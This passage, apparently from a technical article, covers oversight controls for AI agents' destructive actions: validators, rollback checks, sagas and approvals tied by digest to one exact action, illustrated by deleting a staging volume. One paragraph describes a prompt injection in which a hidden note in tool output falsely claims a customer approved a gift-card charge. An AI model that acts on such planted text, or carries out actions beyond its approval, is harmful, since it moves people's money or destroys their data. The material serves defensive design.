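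| Unused | No service is attached now, and none has been for seven days | The provider's attachment list and log |
| Unreferenced | No service configuration, scheduled job or template names vol-17 | The configuration files and the scheduler |
| Recoverable | The 02:00 snapshot exists apart from the volume | The provider's snapshot list |
| Intact | The provider reports no error and no half-finished operation on the volume | The provider's volume record |
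| NotDone | The volume still exists, and no other request to delete it is pending | The provider's volume record and the adapter's log |

The company has to choose the period, here seven days, because "unused" has no fixed meaning. A job that runs on the first of each month may still need a volume that no service uses today. The "unreferenced" clause exists for such cases, and it is the hardest to check because references can be in many places, some of which the validator may not check.

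Checking whether an action has already been done matters more for some actions than for deleting vol-17. A second request to delete vol-17 would probably just fail, but a second payment would move money again. Prisma 8 has a similar check for database changes. Before adding a column, it runs a query to confirm that the column is missing, and it skips any operation whose intended result already exists.

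Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, measured the effect of checking such conditions in the airline tasks of τ²-bench. The tools there execute any well-formed request, even if the airline's policy forbids it. With GPT-4o mini, an older and inexpensive model, 78% of failures left the database wrong without producing an error. The researchers added four small programs that read the database before a change and could reject it. One allowed a cancellation only after checking the fare, the timing, the insurance and whether the passenger had already flown part of the trip. Task success rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a second run with three times as many trials produced almost the same gain.

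The cancellation check accounted for nearly all the improvement. All 161 of its rejections were correct, compared with only 5% of another check's. The programs also added little in a retail test where the tools already enforced their own conditions. If the provider already refuses to delete an attached volume, the validator's "unused" clause mainly makes the refusal earlier and clearer.

### Reading the facts at their source

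The validator should look up these facts itself, even though the agent has usually read most of them already and reusing its readings would save time. The agent's conversation also contains guesses, outdated results and sometimes text from an attacker. In an example from Sankar and colleagues, a tool's output contains a hidden note saying that a customer has approved a charge to a gift card. An agent that believes the note charges the attacker's card. The validator instead reads the shop's own database, where the card does not belong to the customer's account, and a separate record of confirmations, which contains none.

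Yu and colleagues likewise accept facts only from tool results and the user's messages, never from the agent's claims. *PolicyGuide* (2026) is stricter and requires a tool result to confirm any condition a policy depends on, even if the user has stated it as fact. The developer's description of vol-17 as "unused" is therefore a reason to check the attachments but cannot replace the check.

A check can miss a change to a record if it relies on a model to copy a number correctly. Zheng and colleagues gave each record a version number that rises with every change, so that a check can refuse an action if the record has changed since the agent read it. When the check used the number the model wrote in its proposal, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes, compared with none when the software running the agent supplied the number from its own log of the same reading. In 43.7% of its proposals, one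 small model, Phi-4-mini, wrote a different number from the one it had seen. If the record had since advanced to that wrong number, the check passed despite the change.

*ToolGate* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) keeps facts in a separate store. Before each call, the system tests the tool's precondition against the store, and the store changes only if the result satisfies the tool's postcondition. With GPT-5.2, this method solved 45% of a set of tasks on managing code repositories, compared with 39% for the best alternative. These scores don't measure how much harm the method prevented. The store keeps out invented facts, but an outdated reading stays in it until the system queries the source again.

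A validator can also fail by reading outdated data or the wrong resource. In another experiment by Zheng and colleagues, a check read permissions from a cache that refreshed only occasionally, and it let through every action whose permission had just been withdrawn. A check that read the state of a neighbouring resource of the same kind also missed all of these withdrawals, along with 81% of the cases in which the agent had acted on an outdated reading.

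#### When a reading fails

Suppose the request for vol-17's attachments times out and the validator's code treats the missing answer as an empty list. The clause "no service is attached" then becomes true because of a network fault. Sankar and colleagues prevent this by making the absence of errors a condition of its own:

$$\text{allow} \iff \bigvee_i p_i \;\land\; \bigwedge_j r_j \;\land\; \bigwedge_k \lnot f_k \;\land\; \text{ErrorFree}$$

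The checker allows an action only if at least one permit applies, every applicable requirement holds, no prohibition applies, and it has evaluated all of these rules without an error. The researchers used the proof-checking language Lean to prove that their program applies these conditions correctly, but the proof does not cover mistakes in the rules or in the readings. In their τ²-bench runs, agents without the checker made at least 33 changes that the rules forbid, and agents with it made none. Average task success was 70.9% with the checker and 72.7% without it, which was not a significant difference.

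Reddy and colleagues chose the opposite default, letting the agent's request go ahead if one of their programs crashes. This avoids false refusals in an experiment, but it would be a poor choice for deletions. The gate in *Hallucination as Exploit* (2026) can also return "ask" when evidence is incomplete and the action is reversible. It blocks an action if the evidence contradicts it or a required source is missing. Deleting vol-17 is not fully reversible, so the validator should refuse when it cannot read the attachments.

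### What an incomplete contract lets through

A validator checks only the conditions that someone has written down. Zheng and colleagues measured the effect of leaving some out. They collected 3,456 proposed actions from three small language models and replayed them against different versions of the predicate. A change just before execution made the action unsafe in some cases and was harmless in others.

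Without any check, 39.3% of decisions led to an unsafe write. With the full predicate, none did. The researchers then removed one clause at a time:

| Clause removed | Unsafe writes, as a share of all decisions | What got through |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | 8.0% | Every action that a policy change had just forbidden |
| Operational | 6.4% | Actions based on an outdated reading, for 13 of the 16 operations |
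| Duplicate | 4.0% | Repeats of an effect that the agent could not yet see, for 4 of the 16 operations |
| Integrity | 0.0% | Nothing |

The percentages depend heavily on the mix of test cases, so they don't show that policy clauses matter twice as much as duplicate clauses in practice. Each type of hazard made up only about a twelfth of the cases, so the 8.0% figure means that removing the policy clause exposed the system to practically every hazard of that type.

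The result for integrity was zero because the duplicate clause caught the same half-finished operations. When the researchers removed both clauses, a quarter of these cases got through in a test with scripted proposals on a real PostgreSQL database. A team that tested one clause at a time might delete the integrity clause as redundant, and later weaken the duplicate clause without noticing that nothing else covered those cases.

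#### Hazards outside the contract

The researchers also tested five hazards that the contracts did not mention. A file gained a new reference before the system deleted it, an approval expired before the system granted a role, and someone promoted a newer snapshot before the system promoted an older one. In the other two, a second replacement of the same credential was already under way, and a group of machines had no capacity for more workers. The complete predicate allowed the unsafe action in all 20 trials of each hazard.

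This result follows almost by definition, since the researchers chose hazards that the predicate did not cover. It gives no estimate of how often real contracts have such gaps. In the case of the new reference, the contract correctly required that the file have no references, but it checked only a field in the file's own row, and nothing updated that field when the new reference was added to a separate table. Refusing to proceed after any change to the row would have stopped three of the five hazards, but not the new reference or the lack of capacity, because both were recorded elsewhere.

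Zheng and colleagues then tried to repair the deletion contract. They compared the original check with one that also searched the table of references, and with a third version that locked the file's row before searching. Each faced 100 trials in each situation:

| Check before deletion | Unsafe deletions when the reference already existed | Unsafe deletions when another program was just adding it | Median time without a reference |
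|---|---|---|---|
| The file's own row | 100% | 100% | 2.10 ms |
| The row and the table of references | 0% | 100% | 2.11 ms |
| Both, after locking the row | 0% | 0% | 2.31 ms |

The second version fails because the deletion command checks for references in a view of the data taken before it obtains the lock. The other program locks the file's row and adds a reference. The deletion command then starts, takes its view of the tables, and waits for the lock. When the other program finishes, the deletion continues with its old view, which lacks the new reference, and deletes the file. In the third version, the deletion obtains the lock first and then searches with a new command, which finds the reference.

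The repair takes about 0.2 milliseconds, but it works only because the program that adds references acquires the same lock. A customer's validator can't impose that rule on a cloud provider. Even if it searches every known place for references to vol-17 and finds none, an engineer can still add one a second later.

### Writing the contracts

Writing a contract for every operation takes considerable work. Sankar and colleagues needed 45 rules for 43 tools in three areas of τ²-bench. A language model drafted them from the written policies, and the researchers reviewed and corrected the drafts by hand.

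Yu and colleagues tested how far a program can replace that review. They had a language model turn policy documents into rules, which ordinary code then checked against the tool descriptions. The code repaired or rejected 37% of the candidate rules for the airline and 13% of those for the shop. One policy sentence required the agent to authenticate the user before any action. The model turned it into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication, including the two lookup tools needed to authenticate the user. Another rule required the user's confirmation for eight tools that only read data.

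With the surviving rules, the share of changes that broke the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the shop. The airline agent also made only 116 changes instead of 353, so its drop partly reflects a more restricted agent. Some faulty rules pass every structural check. During development, one rule refused 95.9% of the relevant calls in runs where the unprotected agent had completed its task correctly. The researchers found it by replaying old transcripts. A company could do the same with its own logs before switching a rule on.

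*Contract2Tool* (Babu and Iyer, 2026) infers contracts from a tool's documentation and from records of past calls, then uses them to decide which tool an agent should see at each step. Agents completed 98% of tasks with the inferred contracts and 99% with the correct ones, although even the best model reproduced only 77% of the contracts exactly. Contracts inferred from documentation alone showed the agent the right next tool in 84% of steps, and adding records raised this to 100%.

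These results are weak evidence about deletions. All 100 tools were artificial, the calls had no real effects, and the test measured whether agents chose the right tool. The records also came mainly from successful calls, which show what a tool changes but give little information about when it is dangerous. If a company's engineers have always detached services before deleting a volume, its logs contain no record of what happens when they don't, so a model could not learn from them that detaching services is the most important precondition for deleting vol-17. Babu and Iyer recommend that people continue to review contracts for tools that delete, send or share.

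## Making sure the action can be undone

The "recoverable" clause in the contract for vol-17 requires only that the 02:00 snapshot exist separately from the volume. A snapshot can meet that condition and still be useless, for example if it is damaged or nobody on duty has permission to restore it. The stricter condition, rollback readiness, requires someone to show before the commit that a particular person or program can restore the earlier state, how long the restore would take and how much data it would lose.

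### GitLab's missing backups

GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, lost production data on 31 January 2017 although it had four procedures that should have protected it. An engineer was repairing the standby copy of the GitLab.com database, which involved emptying the standby's data directory. The engineer ran the command on the primary server by mistake, and about 300 GB was gone before the command stopped. GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) describes the state of each procedure that night:

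| Procedure | What the engineers found |
|---|---|
| Daily database export to Amazon's cloud storage | The storage was empty. The export program was made for an older version of the database and stopped with an error. Mail servers rejected the error messages because they were not properly signed. |
| Daily disk snapshots at the hosting provider | GitLab had not switched these on for its database servers, because it assumed the other backups were sufficient. |
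| The standby copy | The engineers had already emptied it during the repair. |
| Daily snapshots for refreshing the staging environment | These worked, but the latest scheduled one was almost 24 hours old. |

By chance, an engineer had taken an extra snapshot about six hours earlier to test a change in staging, and GitLab restored the database from that copy. The staging disks were so slow that copying the data took around 18 hours. The staging procedure also strips out webhooks, the settings that notify other programs of events, so the engineers had to recover those separately. GitLab estimated that it lost at least 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and roughly 700 user accounts. Nobody was responsible for the restore procedure, so it had not been tested regularly.

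### Five tests before the commit

An inventory of GitLab's backups would have looked reassuring that morning. A readiness check has to ask for evidence that the inventory does not contain:

| What someone must show | Result for vol-17 |
|---|---|
| A recovery point exists | Pass. The provider lists the 02:00 snapshot. |
| Neither the action nor its credential can destroy it | Partial. Deleting the volume leaves the snapshot in place, but the same credential could delete the snapshot. |
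| Someone has restored it successfully | Fail. Nobody has tried. |
| It is recent enough | Pass, as long as nothing has written to the volume since 02:00. |
| Someone can trigger the restore | Unknown. The developer may delete staging volumes, but may not have permission to restore snapshots. |

If the provider stored vol-17's only snapshot with the volume, as Railway did with the PocketOS backups, deleting the volume would destroy both and the second test would fail. Here the snapshot is stored separately, but the deletion request has an option to remove snapshots too, so one wrong argument could still destroy it. Copying the snapshot to an account that the commit adapter cannot access removes this risk.

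To pass the third test, an engineer restores the snapshot to a new volume, starts the orders-test database from it and checks that the latest records are there. The same exercise would have revealed GitLab's empty storage. Restoring the snapshot also gives a realistic restore time. At roughly 60 megabits per second, the speed of GitLab's staging disks, vol-17's 40 GB would take about an hour and a half.

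Whether a snapshot is recent enough depends on what the system has written since. If the adapter deletes vol-17 at 13:00, the snapshot is 11 hours old. A service that had written 600 records an hour since then would lose 6,600 records. With no service attached, vol-17 loses nothing. But if an engineer attaches a new database at noon and it writes at the same rate, the deletion destroys 600 records that are not in the snapshot.

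The adapter can avoid most of this loss by taking a new recovery point immediately before it acts. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for several agents that work on the same resources at once. Each of its tools has a "prepare" step that saves whatever an undo will need, an "exec" step that makes the change and a "reverse" step that restores the earlier state. Before a tool deletes a database, for example, its "prepare" step copies the database's structure and all its rows, because the deletion destroys the information that the undo needs. However, the system discards these copies when the agent's session commits, so they cannot help someone who discovers the mistake the next morning. A company would have to keep the final snapshot of vol-17 for longer.

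An action should not go ahead if the system fails to save the copy needed to undo it. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) proposes a scheme that sorts agents' actions by how well someone can reverse them. A saved copy can make a file edit count as restorable, but only once the system has confirmed the copy. Otherwise, the edit goes back to the class it would have without one. In 12 test runs where the copy was unavailable, the scheme treated the edit as irreversible and the test program withheld it every time.

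### Rollback, compensation and neither

A snapshot addresses only one type of effect. Waghmare and Sufi say that true rollback, or exact restoration, is possible only when there is a complete record of the earlier state, the authority to write it back without another person's help, and no outsider who has seen or acted on the changed state. For example, Cordon can discard an agent's file changes because they are still private.

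Once an action's effect has reached someone else, a system can usually only compensate for it. A refund returns the customer's money, but the charge and the refund both remain on the statement, and the customer may have missed a rent payment in between.

Some effects cannot be undone. If an agent posts a password in a public channel, an administrator can delete the message and change the password to prevent further logins, but neither step affects what a reader has already copied. For this reason, *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends describing an undo by its consequences. Reverting a local file, for example, does not retract a software release that included it. Only checks made before the commit can prevent effects like these.

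Waghmare and Sufi applied their classes to 536 tools that agents can use. Of the 203 that change anything, they labelled 31 restorable, 18 compensable, 39 hard to recover and 115 irreversible. These labels are drafts produced with AI assistance. When one of the researchers reviewed a sample, again with AI suggestions, 75 of his 148 ratings matched the draft and 67 were more severe. Much of the disagreement came from assumptions about who might see an effect and who could reverse it, which a tool's name does not show.

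### Sagas

Compensation becomes more complicated when a task has several steps. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, developed a method for database transactions that run for hours or days. Holding locks for so long would block everyone else, so they split the work into smaller transactions, T<sub>1</sub> to T<sub>n</sub>, each of which commits immediately. The programmer supplies a compensating transaction, C<sub>i</sub>, for each step that the system may have to reverse. The system then guarantees one of two sequences:

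$$T_1, T_2, \dots, T_n \qquad \text{or} \qquad T_1, \dots, T_j, C_j, \dots, C_2, C_1$$

Either every step completes, or the system compensates for the completed steps in reverse order. A compensation reverses its step's effect on the current data rather than restoring the old value. If step T<sub>1</sub> reserved an airline seat, its compensation C<sub>1</sub> subtracts one from the current number of reservations. Restoring the earlier number would erase any bookings other customers had made since.

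Suppose an agent tries to retire vol-17 in three steps. T<sub>1</sub> removes the volume from the backup schedule, T<sub>2</sub> gives its 40 GB storage allowance to another team, and T<sub>3</sub> deletes it. The provider refuses T<sub>3</sub> because an engineer has just attached a database. The system runs C<sub>2</sub> to take back the allowance, but the other team has already filled the space, so C<sub>2</sub> fails and retrying it will not help. C<sub>1</sub>, which would put the volume back on the backup schedule, has to wait for C<sub>2</sub>, which leaves vol-17 holding a live database with no scheduled backups.

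Garcia-Molina and Salem write that "the system is stuck" in such cases, because it can't finish the saga or abort it. They suggest writing a second version of the compensation that reaches the same result in another way. Here, C<sub>2</sub> could buy another 40 GB instead of reclaiming the old allowance. Otherwise a programmer has to repair the compensation by hand, which they call inelegant but practical. The saga holds no locks during the repair, so other work can continue. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* (Korth, Levy and Silberschatz, 1990) adds that a compensation must finish once the system has decided to start it. A team therefore needs to test its compensations before the commit, just as it tests its snapshots.

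The example also shows why an irreversible step belongs at the end. T<sub>3</sub> needs no compensation within the saga, because no step after it can fail. If the deletion came first and the transfer of the allowance then failed, the system would have to reverse the deletion. Putting the step last does not help if the deletion itself was a mistake.

A system can also recover forwards, by repeating the failed step until it succeeds. Garcia-Molina and Salem recommend this for work that can always finish eventually, such as calculating interest on every account in a bank, and it requires no compensations.

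*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) notes that someone has to identify a compensating operation for every tool an agent uses, and the inputs that operation needs. Cancelling a hotel booking, for example, requires the booking number that the hotel returned, so the system must save it. A history of actions is not enough without these operations. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested a recovery method that kept a journal of an agent's changes but had no registered operations for reversing them. It recovered from 43.9% of faults in tasks that the agent could otherwise complete, compared with 42.8% for retrying. The faults were lost replies, so part of the problem was that the method could not tell whether a change had happened.

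Even working compensations can leave most tasks unfinished. Mohammadi and colleagues ran retail tasks in which each tool call had a 30% chance of an injected fault. Their full system, which also retries calls and prevents duplicates, completed 57% of tasks without leftover effects, while a version based on sagas completed at most 7%. Restoring a checkpoint and replaying the work was nearly as effective as the full system, at 53%. When a compensation fails, their system marks the effect "unresolved" and reports it to the operator.

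### Refusing actions without an undo

Few agent systems offer rollback. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found a mechanism for it in only 27 of 435 works. Some systems that have one will not act without it. Lyu and colleagues require a "reverse" part for every ordinary tool. Tools that cannot have one, such as those that send email or payments, must wait until every agent ahead of them in a fixed order has committed.

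*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) makes recoverability a condition for repairing cloud services. It uses separate agents to detect a failure, diagnose it, attempt a repair and undo the repair if necessary. The system rejects any command that can't be undone, or replaces it with one that can. For example, it moves a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. As the repair agent works, the system records the earlier state of each resource on a stack. The undo agent can then restore these states, starting with the most recent.

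A repair attempt can contain up to 20 commands. Before and after it, STRATUS calculates a severity score:

$$\mu(s) = w_1 |A| + w_2 |V| + w_3 |L|$$

*A* is the set of active alerts, *V* the set of broken service guarantees and *L* the set of unhealthy machines, and the weights *w* are positive. A complete outage has infinite severity. The no-regression rule keeps the changes only if the service is running and its score is no higher than before:

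$$\text{commit} \iff s_{\text{post}} \neq \bot \;\land\; \mu(s_{\text{post}}) \le \mu(s_{\text{pre}})$$

Here $s_{\text{pre}}$ and $s_{\text{post}}$ are the states before and after the attempt, and $\bot$ is a complete outage. In one of the paper's illustrations, moving work off a faulty machine raises the score from 12 to 18 and then lowers it to 9, so STRATUS keeps the changes. In another, installing a bad software version raises the score from 15 to 30, and STRATUS restores the original state.

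With GPT-4o, STRATUS solved 9 of 13 repair problems in the AIOpsLab benchmark, and the next best agent solved 6. Without retries, STRATUS solved 2. When it could retry but not undo its failed attempts, it solved 3, because each new attempt began from the damage left by the last. The sample is small, but the gap between 3 and 9 suggests that undo helps an agent finish its work as well as limiting harm. The full system, with retries and undo, took about 812 seconds per problem, compared with 73 seconds without retries.

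STRATUS also solved 50.0% of 18 problems in a second benchmark, ITBench, where the benchmark's own agent solved 9.2%. This result is less convincing because in eight of the problems, STRATUS cleared the artificial fault by restarting a component, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge may not work for real failures. The evidence for this kind of rollback still comes mainly from code repositories and test environments, according to *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of research on cloud reliability.

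The no-regression guarantee depends on a perfect undo and on only one agent making changes at a time. It also applies only to the state after each attempt, so customers may experience the state that scored 30 before the undo takes effect. The score also doesn't count harm that triggers no alert. Deleting vol-17 would leave the score unchanged even if the volume held the only copy of last year's test results, so the rule that every command needs an undo would have to protect that data.

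For vol-17, the equivalent of moving a file is to disable the volume and delete it later. The length of the delay determines which mistakes people can catch. A 48-hour hold that starts on Tuesday ends on Thursday, which may be weeks before a monthly job tries to use the volume and fails.

### Work that others have done since

Restoring the old state perfectly can still cause new damage. In one experiment by Waghmare and Sufi, an agent edited a file and a colleague then changed a different paragraph. Restoring the original file removed both edits. In another, the agent created a database table, someone added a row, and the undo deleted the table along with the row. A check that compared the result with the original state would have passed in both cases.

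In a test with Git, a system that records successive versions of code, the agent saved a version and a contributor then saved another. The usual undo command removes the latest version from the branch, so it removed the contributor's version and kept the agent's. These were small, scripted tests, so they show that such losses are possible but not how often they occur.

An undo therefore needs its own check for later changes. In the file experiment, a merge of the saved, edited and current versions removed the agent's change and kept the colleague's paragraph. When the agent and the colleague had edited the same line, the merge stopped and left the file as it was. Software cannot decide every such case. Korth and colleagues give the example of a customer who returns a purchase after the shop has already ordered replacement stock and added the customer to its mailing list. Whether to cancel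 the order or remove the name depends on the shop's policy, which cannot be worked out from the original sale.

A restoration may also erase things that other people still refer to. After recovering its database, GitLab added 100,000 to the counters that assign identifiers, so that new records could not reuse the identifiers of lost ones. An engineer who finds vol-17 missing may create a replacement and start writing to it. Anyone who later restores the 02:00 snapshot should put it on a separate volume to avoid overwriting the engineer's new data.

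## Tying the approval to the exact action

Once the checks have passed, someone has to approve the deletion, and that approval should authorise only one prepared action. If an approver agrees to delete vol-17 and keep its snapshot, the commit adapter must not accept the same approval for vol-18, for a deletion that also removes the snapshot, or for a second request the following week.

### Dynamic linking in payments

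European law ties approval of an online payment to its exact details through a rule known as dynamic linking. Under Article 5 of Delegated Regulation 2018/389, a bank that has to authenticate a payer must tell the payer the amount and the payee, and generate an authentication code specific to both. Any change to either invalidates the code. If a customer confirms a payment of €200 to a plumber and malicious software then swaps the plumber's account for another, the bank can no longer accept the code.

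The rule covers only the amount and the payee. For a batch of payments, the code must be specific to the total amount and the listed payees, so under the rule as worded, someone could move €50 from one listed payee's share to another's without invalidating the code. Amount and payee cover most of what a thief would want to change in a single payment, but a deletion can't be protected by checking so few fields. In the record for vol-17, the most dangerous field may be "Delete snapshots too?". An approval that covered only the operation and the target would still be valid if that field changed, so the approval has to cover the whole record.

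The EU is replacing its payment rules, and the new Payment Services Regulation keeps dynamic linking. Article 85 of an April 2026 compromise text from the Council of the EU requires banks to link each remote payment to "a specific amount and a specific payee". For some payments at a shop terminal, it allows other security measures with the same effect. Article 85a adds an exception for recurring transfers. The payer authenticates only once, when setting up an agreement that states how often the payee may collect money, how much, and when the amount can vary.

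The regulation is not yet law. *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026) reports that the Council adopted its position on 29 October 2026 by 27 votes to 0, but that the European Parliament still had to hold its second reading. *Ue*, a report by the Italian news agency Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor, says the regulation will take effect in stages, 18 to 21 months after publication. *PSD3 and PSR*, a guide for financial technology companies by the law firm A&L Goodbody, says new technical standards will replace Delegated Regulation 2018/389. Article 5 will therefore probably apply until at least the middle of 2028.

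### What an approval has to contain

To compare the approved action with the one it is about to execute, the adapter needs both in the same form. *Faramesh* (2026), a design for controlling what agents execute, explains that the forms often differ because a model may write the same action differently each time, and two tools may perform the same operation with different parameter names or defaults. Comparing the raw text would reject harmless variations, so the system first converts every action to its canonical form, the one agreed way of writing it.

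Two proposals for tying an approval to the exact action use the JSON Canonicalization Scheme, a standard that puts fields in a fixed order and writes each value in a fixed way. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) tests existing approval systems and compares them with a new gateway. *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026) proposes a format for signed approvals.

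Small differences in formatting change the digest. Python writes the decimal number forty as "40.0", while the standard requires "40". Kodathala and colleagues found that Microsoft's approval toolkit uses Python's format. For three of the five decimal numbers they tried, a checking program in another language would have computed a different digest and blocked a valid action. Schrock avoids the problem by permitting only whole numbers and writing amounts of money as text. His format also rejects a record that contains the same field name twice, because two programs could use different values.

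Some equivalent requests differ in more than formatting. The gateway by Kodathala and colleagues converts file paths to their full form and email addresses to lower case, and it rejects any argument not listed in the tool's description. For vol-17, a request that omits "Delete snapshots too?" is equivalent to one that states the provider's default, so the canonical form includes that default in both cases. Simplifying a request too much is more dangerous than simplifying it too little. If the conversion dropped the account and environment, staging and production volumes with the same name could have the same canonical form, and approval for one would cover the other.

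The system then computes the digest *h* of the prepared action *A*:

$$h = \text{SHA-256}(\text{canonical}(A))$$

SHA-256 turns a record of any length into 256 bits, and its designers intended that nobody could find two records with the same result.

The digest identifies the action. The approval must also show who agreed, under which rules and for how long, so Schrock puts this information in a second record, which the approver signs. For vol-17, it could look like this (with an invented digest, shortened):

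| Field | Value | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Action digest | 8c41… | Use for a different action |
| Policy | Staging deletions, version 12, with a digest of its text | Use under rules the approver's decision did not consider |
| Requester | The developer | Approval by the person who asked |
| Approver | A storage engineer | Doubt about who agreed |
| Nonce | A long random number | A second use |
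| Validity | Tuesday, 10:06 to 14:00 | Use long after the decision |

A nonce is a number that the system uses only once. Computing the signature requires the approver's private key, but anyone with the matching public key can check it. Schrock recommends keeping the private key in the approver's phone or a security key, which asks for a fingerprint or PIN before signing. He also describes older systems in which the operator of the approval service signs on the approver's behalf, so the signature is evidence only of the operator's claim that the approver agreed.

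Before executing an action *A′* at time *t*, the adapter checks:

$$\text{accept} \iff \text{digest}(A') = h \;\land\; p' = p \;\land\; t_0 \le t \le t_1 \;\land\; n \notin U \;\land\; \text{Verify}(K, \sigma)$$

Here *p* is the policy version in the approval and *p′* is the version now in force. The approval is valid from *t*<sub>0</sub> to *t*<sub>1</sub>, *n* is its nonce, and *U* is the set of nonces already used. *Verify* checks the signature *σ* on the approval record *K*. The adapter has to look up the nonce and mark it as used in one indivisible step. Otherwise, two copies of the adapter could both find it unused and both act.

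Suppose the storage engineer signs at 13:00, and two minutes later the adapter receives a request in which "Delete snapshots too?" has changed from "No" to "Yes". The adapter computes the digest of this request, gets 5b7e… instead of 8c41…, and refuses. It doesn't need to know why snapshots matter. Other changes fail other comparisons:

| Change after the approval | Comparison that fails |
|---|---|
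| The target becomes vol-71 | Action digest |
| Someone alters the action and also puts its new digest in the approval | Signature |
| The company issues version 13 of its deletion policy | Policy |
| The request arrives at 14:10 | Validity |
| The same request arrives again at 13:05 | Nonce |
| The request lists the same fields in a different order | None, because the canonical form is the same |
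| An engineer attaches a database to vol-17 | None, because the record has not changed |

The last row shows the main limit of this method. The digest covers the record but not the current state of the volume, so the adapter has to check that state again before it acts.

The policy and validity checks can also be inconvenient. Because the approval includes a digest of the policy's text, correcting a spelling mistake in the policy would invalidate every pending approval. The 15-minute validity period in Schrock's example would have ended long before the storage engineer looked at the request. A longer period accommodates slow approvers but leaves more time for the facts to change.

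An adapter can also avoid receiving the action twice by storing the approved action and executing that copy. Pan and Hou's system does this, as does the gateway by Kodathala and colleagues, which refuses if the agent resubmits the action with different arguments. Kodathala and colleagues used Tamarin, a program for analysing security protocols, to prove that each approval in their design covers one action and permits one execution. The proof relies on three stated assumptions, including that the approver's page shows the action accurately.

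### Approvals that cover too much

Many approval prompts cover more than one action. If the developer allows the agent to use the "delete volume" tool, that permission applies to every volume the tool can reach. If the developer approves a session, the agent can take any action the session permits until it ends. Approving a summary such as "delete the unused staging volume" is no safer, because the summary doesn't tie the approval to a specific volume. A code from an authenticator app shows that someone with the right device was present, but the code would be the same for any action. Dynamic linking is meant to correct that weakness in payments.

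Kodathala and colleagues compared approvals of a run or session with approvals of an exact action, as part of a set of 27,108 scripted trials. The broader approvals allowed a changed action, a repeated action or an overextended permission every time, while the researchers' gateway stopped all three. This result is almost true by definition, since an approval that contains no arguments gives the system nothing to check the action's arguments against. It is still relevant to real products, because most of the security advisories Santos-Grueiro examined involved an approval that didn't cover the executed action.

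Approving every action separately can be impractical, so some systems offer an "allow similar actions" option. Kodathala and colleagues set strict limits on such permissions. Every argument must match the approved one unless the permission explicitly leaves it open, and each open argument needs its own limit. The permission also expires and has a maximum number of uses. For example, a company could let the agent delete up to five staging volumes before Friday, provided that no service has used them for 30 days. This resembles the EU's exception for recurring transfers, where the payer agrees to the terms once. But while a mistaken transfer may be refundable, the agent could delete a volume that no person had looked at and that may not be recoverable.

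### The Guarded Commits contract

Bindschaedler and colleagues add the route by which an action reached the adapter to the checks on the action itself. Their system keeps approvals in a ledger, a log to which programs can add entries but whose existing entries they cannot change. When a task starts, a trusted component fixes the policy version and the part of the ledger on which the task may rely. The adapter then acts only if four conditions hold:

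1. The task passed through the approval step required for the path it took. Suppose any engineer can approve deletions in staging, but only the database lead can approve them in production. If the task ended up on the production path, an engineer's approval from the staging path does not count. The runtime records the path, and the language model never supplies it.
2. The approver decided under the policy version and ledger state fixed at the start of the task.
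3. The action is identical to the approved one. If the approver edited it, for example by adding a final snapshot, the record contains digests of the original, the edit and the result, and the adapter can execute only the result.
4. If the decision came from an earlier approval or an automatic rule, it meets the additional tests for that source.

The second condition makes decisions easier to audit, but it doesn't ensure that the latest policy allows the action. If the company bans staging deletions at noon, a task that started at 10:00 still satisfies this condition at 13:00, because the adapter uses the policy version fixed at the start. An adapter that follows the contract therefore needs to check the current policy separately.

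Bindschaedler and colleagues compared the contract with existing agent products, policy checkers and workflow engines, and found none that provided all four conditions by default. GitHub's branch protection, for instance, links an approval to the state of the code change, but it doesn't record the policy version or preserve the other evidence the reviewer saw, such as test results.

#### Reusing a past decision

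People often review the same thing repeatedly, so the contract allows the system to reuse an earlier decision if the policy version is the same, the canonical form of the context matches exactly, and the earlier reviewer's credentials are still sufficient. If any of these conditions isn't met, a person must review the action. For each reuse, the system adds a new ledger record that names the earlier decision and contains the digests for the current action. Each reuse must trace back to an original decision made by a person or by a rule that the policy permits.

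The researchers replayed 271,035 public records of reviews to see how often this would save work. The records covered code changes written by agents on GitHub, machine translations that Wikipedia editors corrected, and suggestions from a writing assistant. The replay processed the records in order, so it could reuse only earlier decisions. In a second version, automatic rules also skipped some reviews of code and translations.

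| | Code changes | Translations | Writing suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | 33,056 | 236,532 | 1,447 |
| Reviews avoided through reuse | 0.9% | 16.8% | 72.0% |
| Reviews avoided through reuse and rules | 8.5% | 25.0% | 72.0% (no rule) |
| Avoided reviews in which the person had decided differently | about 1% | about 42% | about 38% |

The bottom row refers to the version with rules where there was one. The records don't show who was right, so a different decision is not necessarily a better one. But the high figures are a reason to be careful about what counts as "the same context". The canonical form for translations contained the source text and the language pair, but not the machine's draft. For writing suggestions, it contained the preceding text but not the suggestion. Reviewers may have decided differently because they saw different drafts or suggestions. Bindschaedler and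 colleagues write that reuse is safe only if the canonical form contains everything relevant to the decision or another check covers whatever it leaves out.

The rule for translations performed worst. It skipped review of short passages from low-risk sources if they passed terminology and structure checks. People had made a different decision in about 63% of the additional cases it skipped. The researchers found that these disagreements included many edits the checks could not have anticipated, such as smoother wording or reordered phrases. The ledger still showed which rule was responsible.

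Exact reuse would save almost nothing for deletions. Once the provider has deleted vol-17, nobody needs to delete it again, and a request for vol-18 has a different canonical form. The rate is also low for code changes because developers rarely submit the same change twice.

The replay is evidence that the design is feasible. For all 252,386 records that included the reviewed text, the system reproduced the stored digest. In a separate test of the first condition, the validator made no errors on 999 artificial plans. But none of the public records contained proof of the reviewers' credentials, so the replay measured how often contexts recurred but not how often the full contract would have allowed reuse. There is also no evidence yet that the design prevents more mistakes in deployment.

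An action can match its approval exactly even when the decision to approve it was wrong. If an agent prepares a deletion of the wrong volume and the approver misses the error, all four conditions can hold and the adapter will delete that volume.

### Receipts for outsiders

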